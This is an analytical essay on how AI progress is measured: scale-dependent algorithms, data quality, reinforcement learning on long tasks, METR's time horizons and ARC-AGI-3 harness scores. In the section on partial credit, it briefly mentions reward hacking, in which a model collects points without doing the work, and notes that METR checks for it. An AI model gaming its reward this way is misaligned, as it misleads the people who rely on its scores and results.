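If a developer trained the same Transformer every year with five times as much compute as the year before, the fitted curves imply that its advantage over an LSTM would grow about 1.9-fold a year, even if the developer invented nothing. Someone who compared each new model with the LSTM would see what looked like steady algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the mistake as taking the growing benefit of one algorithm for a series of new ones.

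Gundlach and colleagues calculated efficiency gains for a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers of increasing size. The models' efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't improve relative to ordinary Transformers, because the mixture-of-experts design saves a constant factor of about two at every size. Any yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which older method is used as the baseline. If training compute stopped growing, the part of the progress that comes from scale would stop too, which also matters for forecasts about automated AI research.

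A method whose benefit grows with scale is also hard to recognise early. It may save little compute in a small experiment, or even use more, so researchers can't be sure of finding it without large training runs.

The weak point of the 2023 estimate is that it extends the LSTM curve by five orders of magnitude, from runs that used less than 10^17 FLOP. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction, with the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP, would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The first version of the paper put it at 6,930, about twice the current figure. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and an LSTM tuned with similar care might have a better exponent. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, which left little room for such tuning.

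Earlier evidence on the exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that found Transformers gained more from scale than LSTMs did, but also a translation study that found little difference between Transformers and a hybrid design. Their Transformer exponent agrees well with another group's, so the LSTM exponent is the main uncertainty.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had also estimated the Transformer's gain, at only 7.2-fold. Their main formula used the same α and β for every architecture, so it could not capture a large advantage that appears with scale. The two papers' estimates differ by a factor of 6.5 for total progress but by a factor of almost 50 for the Transformer.

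### How much comes from better text

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) varied both the training methods and the text, whereas Gundlach and colleagues didn't experiment with different text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text. They then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

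Replacing GPT-2's recipe with that of a recent open model, OLMo-2, cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, while replacing its 2019 training text with a 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, cut it by a factor of 12. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb's makers started from a much larger part of the web and trained a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

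Multiplying those factors would give 44. When Patel and Han changed both at once, they measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold in six years, so the savings overlap. They describe the two effects as mostly independent because adding them explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add in test scores don't have to multiply as compute savings. Their yearly rate is close to the 1.6 that METR cites in its study of the NanoGPT speedrun.

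The result may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of training text matters most when a network has little room for useless information. A large network can absorb mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. Many improvements to networks were also meant to keep large training runs stable, and this added stability saves nothing in small runs that would have been stable anyway.

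Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that better data accounted for most of the improvement. Millidge objects to calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". In Ho's summary of the evidence, developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and to synthetic text, which other models write, and they spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

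Millidge concedes that new methods have begun to matter more, including Muon, DeepSeek's changes to attention, and reinforcement learning. But Millidge thinks even reinforcement learning owes much to better data, because it started to work once pretrained models were good enough to earn some reward. DQN failed at Montezuma's Revenge because it almost never earned any reward to learn from.

Ho agrees that better data probably accounts for most of the progress, and points out that scale-dependent methods can't easily explain why models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues attribute less of the progress to data. They cite a comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although the makers of one newer collection claim a tenfold gain. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Gundlach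 and colleagues used loss on one kind of text, which can't show whether a different collection would make a model better at answering questions.

### What else the figures count

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can make training look very efficient. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, a 33-fold reduction that leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Synthetic text raises the same problem of what to count. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find rapid progress, which is one reason Ho doubts that data explains all of it.

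Steven Byrnes opens *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* with three similar estimates of how long the compute requirement takes to halve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found about eight months, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed about six. The third estimate, about seven and a half months, comes from the falling price of using open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the price of using a model can fall without any change in the cost of training one.

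Developers can also tune models to well-known tests, which raises scores more than it improves the models. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates only slightly, because the models also get better at other things.

The true rate might be higher if improvements made after pretraining are counted. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. They also need more compute each time someone uses them, so some of the computing has moved from training to use. Anthropic has informally estimated that work after pretraining yields a threefold gain each year, but hasn't explained how it reached that figure. Developers publish too little about the compute they use at this stage for anyone to calculate a reliable trend.

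### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's estimate is for catching up to a level of capability that another model has already reached. The rate of algorithmic improvement can be quite different for moving the frontier, which means training a model that is better than any before it.

Suppose the best model took 10^25 FLOP to train, and a year later a rival matches it with 10^24, so catch-up progress was tenfold. But the rival can copy methods that the leader had to discover, and it may have trained on the leader's outputs (distillation), whereas the leader has no better model to learn from. If the leader's own improvements tripled its efficiency, another run of 10^25 FLOP would have an effective compute of 3 × 10^25, rather than the 10^26 that catch-up progress would suggest. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months and with less training compute. Ho finds this unsurprising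 if methods improve several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek used distillation.

Scale-dependent methods have the opposite effect, because they save the most compute in the largest runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold over roughly a decade. Moore's law would have given a 32-fold gain in ten years, so a developer at that scale may have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

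## Reinforcement learning on long tasks for language models

Most estimates of algorithmic progress cover pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text. No text gives the right next action for an agent halfway through repairing an unfamiliar program, so developers train language models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, using a program to check the results.

A model with random weights would learn nothing this way. If it picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of writing one particular ten-token line of code would be 1 in 10^50. A pretrained model has already learned from a great deal of code and mathematics, so on many problems a few of its attempts are right, which is enough for reinforcement learning to start.

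DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the best-known early case. DeepSeek took the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 and trained it on problems whose answers a program could check, without first showing it any worked solutions. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put this training at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. The training would have taken about two days on the 2,048 GPUs used to pretrain V3.

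Reinforcement learning for Reflection's Beam, from 2026, took about 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice the 3.2 million used for pretraining. Each rollout took about four GPU-minutes, including its share of the updates.

### One training cycle

In a typical cycle in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a model attempts 48 mathematics problems 16 times each, which gives 768 rollouts. A checker gives each attempt a score of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

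advantage = attempt's score − average score on that problem

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The update raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages, which the program usually rescales first. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

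Credit assignment is also a problem here. A successful attempt may include a mistake that the model later corrected, and the update makes that mistake more likely along with the correct steps. These effects take many attempts to average out.

### Why the cycle is slow

During pretraining, chips can process all the tokens of a text at once, because the text already exists. In a rollout, the model has to write each token before starting the next. Khatri and colleagues normally allowed 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 for the solution. At 50 tokens a second, an attempt that used them all would take almost five minutes, and extra chips running other attempts wouldn't shorten it. If the average attempt took 80 seconds and the update had to wait for the longest one, many chips would be idle for over three minutes in every cycle.

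Software tasks take longer still, because the model has to run programs and wait for tests to finish, and writing faster doesn't shorten that wait. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At four times human speed, an agent would need four hours for a task that takes a person 16. A four-week training run has time for only 168 such attempts in a row, while Khatri and colleagues' longest run made 7,400 updates.

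After all that work, a pass/fail score provides very little information. If the chance of success is p, the average is

bits per rollout = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

This never exceeds one bit, and it falls towards zero when the model nearly always fails:

| Chance of success | Bits per rollout | Groups of 16 attempts with identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 19% |
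| 1% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98% |

Pretraining provides far more information. At the speedrun's target loss of 3.28, each token of text gives the model an average of 4.7 bits that it couldn't predict, so a text as long as one of Khatri and colleagues' longest attempts would give it about 68,000 bits. This comparison slightly understates the value of reinforcement learning, since many of those bits concern details like an author's choice of synonym, while the pass/fail bit concerns exactly what the developer wants. Still, 100 million pass/fail scores contain at most 12.5 megabytes.

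On a longer task, the model takes more computation to get each bit of information, and it may also need more bits, as it did in Hilton and colleagues' digit game.

### Getting more from each hour

Asynchronous training removes much of the waiting. Khatri and colleagues compared two versions. In the older one, some GPUs generate a large batch of attempts, and others train on it in several updates. In the newer one, PipelineRL, generation never stops, and the generating GPUs switch to the new weights as soon as an update is finished, even in the middle of an attempt. Both versions reached about the same final performance, but PipelineRL used much less compute because the GPUs spent less time idle.

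A drawback of letting updates run ahead of generation is that different versions of the model may write different parts of one attempt. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let updates run up to eight steps ahead, but in OpenAI Five's early training, data eight versions old had slowed learning considerably. The language-model recipe corrects for the data's age. If the current model is twice as likely to write a token as the version that wrote it, the token counts double in the update, up to a limit. This may partly explain why the recipe tolerates older data.

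Faster generation helps more than faster updates, because most of the GPUs in a run like Beam's are generating rollouts. If generation became twice as fast and engineers rebalanced the GPUs between generation and updates, Beam's cluster could produce about 1.7 times as many rollouts. Doubling the speed of updates instead would give only about 1.1 times as many.

However, the fast software that generates text is separate from the software that trains the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the correction for age. The mismatch is worst in the network's last layer. When Khatri and colleagues switched that layer to 32-bit arithmetic, the highest score they expected the model to reach rose from 52% to 61%. A faster but less exact generator could therefore make training worse overall.

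Developers can also limit the length of attempts. Khatri and colleagues inserted a sentence telling the model that its time was up, after which it had to answer. They stopped using problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time, since these took up compute and taught it little.

Partial credit provides more information from each attempt. Suppose a task has five stages, and the model completes each one half the time if it gets that far. It finishes the whole task in 3% of attempts. A pass/fail score gives 0.2 bits per attempt, and 60% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. Scoring the number of stages completed gives 1.9 bits per attempt, nearly ten times as many, and almost every group contains attempts with different scores.

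Someone has to choose the stages, as with OpenAI Five's extra rewards. A model may also learn to collect the points without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. METR looks for this when it tests models, and people review the suspicious runs before it publishes a result.

All these remedies need tasks for the model to practise on. A mathematics problem needs only a stored answer, and Khatri and colleagues could train on the same 53,000 problems repeatedly. A software task needs a working copy of the program, the right tools, and tests that accept every correct solution and reject the wrong ones. Running thousands of these environments at once, as Reflection did, gives the model more attempts per day but does not shorten a four-hour attempt.

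### What more compute buys

Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how performance grows with compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and had the model attempt each of them 16 times after every 100 updates. The scores followed an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^B)

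The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, the midpoint is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 2. It scores 28% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 4,000, 52% after 8,000 and 58% after 16,000. Doubling the compute again to 32,000 adds less than two points. By then a faster cluster would mostly help the model reach the same ceiling sooner.

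Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by prediction. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and the next 50,000 followed it closely. They also sorted the choices a developer makes by whether they change the speed of learning or its ceiling:

| Choice | Effect in the experiments |
|---|---|
| PipelineRL | faster, about the same ceiling |
| Different ways of rescaling advantages | little difference |
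| 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer | higher ceiling |
| Newer loss functions (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Longer attempts | slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Larger model | much higher ceiling |

The larger model, a mixture of experts, overtook the small one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

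Some of these distinctions became less clear when Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then reversed them one at a time. Most of the altered recipes reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Going back to the older DAPO loss, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, the model would need 16% more compute to reach 90% of its possible gain. The ceiling varied by about two percentage points across repeated runs of the full recipe, so a small difference between two recipes may be luck.

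The batch sizes and lengths that work best in a long run score worse in a short one, so quick experiments can mislead developers. The same is true of pretraining methods whose benefit grows with scale. Fitting the whole curve of scores helps, but its ceiling is hard to estimate before the scores start to level off.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most training runs end long before that happens. It proposes a simpler formula, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both formulas fitted the early data very well and reliably predicted mathematics results at up to twice the compute, but predictions for coding and planning varied more. Most of Khatri and colleagues' predictions also covered only a doubling. Beam's steadily rising scores fit either formula, so they don't show that its ceiling is far away.

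Khatri and colleagues also worked only with mathematics and coding problems that the model answers in one go. They leave tasks with many rounds of action and response to future work, so an eight-hour software task may not follow the same curve.

### Measuring how long a task models can do

The tasks behind METR's 50% time horizon come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people METR hires to time them have about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, METR averages the times of the people who succeeded. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

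chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^slope)

When the task length equals the horizon, the chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours, since it may finish much sooner.

The table shows some of METR's results. The first four come from METR (2026), which recalculated older models' horizons in January with a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
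|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6, 7 or 17 a year.

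The choice of tasks affects the trend. With the larger set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Switching to the larger set was enough to shorten the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It affects the trend less, because a 20% cut is only a third of a doubling. Cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% would lengthen the average doubling time since GPT-4 by about 5%.

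A bigger problem is that the tasks are too short for the most capable models. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Its set has few tasks that are long enough, so METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound.

An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested the earlier part of the trend by allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including from failed attempts and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the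 doubling time too, but this is untested.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early rise in time horizons from GPT-4 look too impressive. But the horizon still doubled about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, which is outside the range where difficulty barely changes.

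### Half the time is not most of the time

On METR's older set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. On METR's fitted curve, a 95% success rate would correspond to tasks of about four minutes.

The tasks a model can complete 80% of the time are inevitably shorter than those it can complete half the time. If a model makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps, it has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22. Halving the rate of mistakes doubles both numbers. This is one way steady gains in reliability can produce long horizons. METR's original paper gives greater reliability and a better ability to recover from mistakes as the main causes of the rise in horizons.

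But GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon, while a constant rate of mistakes would make it only about three times as long. Task difficulty depends on more than length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result, and their lengths are based on how long they took people who were new to the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents did worse on the company's own research tasks. From March to October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By comparison, a model with a 16-hour horizon, whose success rate falls as steeply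 with task length as GPT-5's, should complete about 70% of six-hour tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do. He is right about the level of ability, but the case against the trend is weaker, since the success rate on OpenAI's longest tasks still rose 2.7-fold in seven months. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models.

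In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because no program can check whether a research idea is good, and people may need months to find out.

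### How much of the rise is due to faster learning

The timing suggests that reinforcement learning made a large difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress, including METR's horizon and Epoch's own index, which combines many tests. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results and checked which best predicted later ones. On three of the four measures, the best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. For METR's horizon, a straight line on Epoch's scale means a constant doubling time. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

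The exception was WeirdML, where progress didn't speed up. It is a set of unusual machine learning problems on which models have five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work, which would fit the idea that training on checkable tasks caused the acceleration elsewhere. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change in pace.

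Epoch's study can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of two other changes that came at about the same time. Models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and developers let them use more compute on each question. Both changes probably help on long tasks even without further training.

Data from OpenAI make pretraining a less likely explanation for the early part of the acceleration. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the pretraining loss OpenAI published for its models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. He infers that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and from training after pretraining. However, OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text, and a change in how its models tokenize text may have affected the comparison. Pretraining has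 improved again since GPT-5.3, so it may have contributed more to the latest gains.

If reinforcement learning were the whole explanation, its growth should have produced larger jumps. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for its reasoning model o3 as for o1. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought such increases might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. METR's measurements at the time put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. He estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, a moderate speedup. The S-shaped curve may explain this, since a tenfold increase in compute brings little improvement once a model is close to its ceiling on the available tasks.

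Asynchronous training and better loss functions let a model learn more from each GPU-hour, but developers also increased the number of GPU-hours. Beam's reinforcement learning used 70 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's. Without comparable figures for the models in METR's table, it's impossible to say how much of their progress came from better methods and how much from more compute.

By late 2026, AI systems were also speeding up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from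 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also acknowledges that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

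## ARC-AGI-3 and learning a new game while playing it

Programs that play Atari games or Go, and coding agents, learn by changing their weights during training. A language model can also learn within a single session, while its weights stay fixed. Before it produces each token, it processes the record of the session so far. If that record shows that a blue square moved left each time the model pressed a certain key, the model can use that key to move the square. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effects last only as long as the model has access to the record.

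*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test of how quickly AI models can learn unfamiliar games while playing them. The test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. Its in-house studio invented 135 games for the test. Twenty-five are public, and ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private for scoring.

### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine rules the player has already worked out.

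ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that at least two testers solved each one. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, while algorithms on the Atari 100k benchmark get nearly two hours of play per game.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people:

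level score = (human baseline / model's actions)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. A model that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. For example, a model might finish three levels of a five-level game:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score |
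|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 100 | 9% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | not completed | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not reached | 0% |

The game score is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 9) / 15, or 11.8%. At the human pace, the same three levels would have earned 40%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so the attempt at level 4 would end after 200.

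A model can earn extra credit for beating the baseline on a level, which can make up for a slower level in the same game. ARC Prize describes the limit as 115% per level, though its formula would allow 132%. A model's score for a game can't exceed 100%.

An average person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Testers who gave up early missed the levels that count most, and squaring lowers slow players' scores more than the small bonus raises fast players' scores.

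### From half a percent to 62.7%

The best score at the March 2026 release was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, calculated with the scoring rule from April. Under the original rule, which compared models with the second-best of the ten human players, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

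Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra in September.

| Model | Date | Score on the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

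Part of the gap between the last two models may come from their settings. ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it only at high reasoning effort, while Astra's 62.7% came from its maximum setting. At high effort Astra scored 54.8%, although the two companies' "high" settings may not involve the same amount of reasoning.

### What the harness keeps

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes in its visible replies but not its private reasoning, which matters a great deal in a test of learning within a session.

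OpenAI investigated after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each turn from past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. At one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold about 42 frames. People take about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so the model could lose the start of a level before finishing it.

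OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long session instead of deleting its beginning. With its weights unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and wrote a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize had reasons to keep the harness simple. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness while working with three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that the format of the test was not holding models back and that results from harnesses tailored to particular games are poor evidence of general ability. The first conclusion is less convincing, because retained reasoning and compaction nearly tripled the score, and these are features of OpenAI's ordinary products rather than strategies for these games.

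The two organisations also disagreed about whether the standard harness was equally fair to every company. ARC Prize replied that provider-specific settings would make comparisons less fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute was about whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it had, the interface explains part of the July gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

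### Why 99.9% is not a later score

When OpenAI released Astra, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The second, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning between requests and uses OpenAI's compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

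Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from the same model taking the same test with a different memory, so the difference doesn't show improvement over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. The fair comparison with Sol is Astra's 62.7%.

The bottom row suggests that keeping private reasoning explains only part of the gain. With reasoning switched off, there should be little or none to keep, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Better handling of the visible record probably accounts for much of the improvement. The visible record could also explain why Astra did better on the standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort, because a model without private reasoning has to do more of its thinking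 in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

ARC Prize now reports both results because they serve different purposes. The standard harness tests different companies' models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. The Provider Adapter seems better for comparing a model with a person, since the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

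### Fewer actions, at a price

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so Astra was compared with fairly capable players.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. In one game, it wrote the lengths of several moving parts in a kind of algebra, then listed the order in which to extend and shorten them. Once it had worked out the rules, it could plan a series of moves without trying them in the game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 had also turned games into algebra, which researchers hadn't seen a model do before.

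The leading models tend either to fail at a game or, once they have worked it out, to play about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected models to keep wasting actions even after they learned to finish the games. Much of the rise since March therefore probably comes from models working out more games, and less from their gradually using fewer actions per game.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but action efficiency is only one kind of learning efficiency. The score counts moves in the game but not the reasoning between them, so it measures sample efficiency. Astra used a lot of computing to achieve that efficiency. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the 99.9% run over 55 games, or about $342 a game. It paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

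More reasoning sometimes made the test cheaper. On the standard harness, Astra cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum. A model that hasn't worked out the rules keeps making moves, and it has to process the game again for each one. The Provider Adapter reduced computing as well as actions. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Across all runs, the adapter was about 3.7 times faster.

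The low scores in March may also have exaggerated how badly models learned. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings in place of grids. People had needed fewer steps than models on the original games, but on the text versions the best human play no longer had that advantage over the best runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison covers only five games, and the text versions couldn't copy the spatial puzzles exactly. Even so, some of the later gains on ARC-AGI-3 could come from better reading of grids.

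### Practice on similar games

Developers might have trained their models on games much like these. ARC Prize believes this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier tests, which used coloured grid puzzles. While solving one, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours without being told which number meant which colour. A developer could also generate millions of new puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them.

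ARC-AGI-3's private games are more difficult than its public ones and share few mechanics with them, so memorising the public games should help little. But the public games and their format are well known. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and programs had already played over a million games. Although ARC Prize can keep the private games secret, it has no way to inspect what a company trains on.

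Training on similar games can still produce real adaptation. In 2023 a DeepMind team used reinforcement learning to train an agent called AdA on a vast range of generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. AdA got several tries at each task and kept its memory between them, so it earned more reward if it explored first and then used what it had found. The team then froze AdA's weights and gave it new tasks in the same world. It adapted within minutes, about as quickly as people did.

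If Astra had similar practice, its result on unseen games would still show fast learning within a session. But it would be weaker evidence that Astra can quickly learn other kinds of unfamiliar work, since AdA learned quickly in the kind of world it had trained in.

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and says it has matched and passed people in action efficiency, but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most real situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the 99.9% score as the most the test can measure. That is true of the Provider Adapter result, but there is still room to improve the score on the standard harness.

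### Whether models need to keep learning after release

Astra's notes last for only one game, while ARC Prize's testers played about nine games in a session and could get used to the format. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that this kind of forgetting seriously limits what language models can do at work. An employee improves over months of corrections and small discoveries, but a model loses what it learned when the session ends. Patel doubted that written summaries could preserve such knowledge outside fields like programming.

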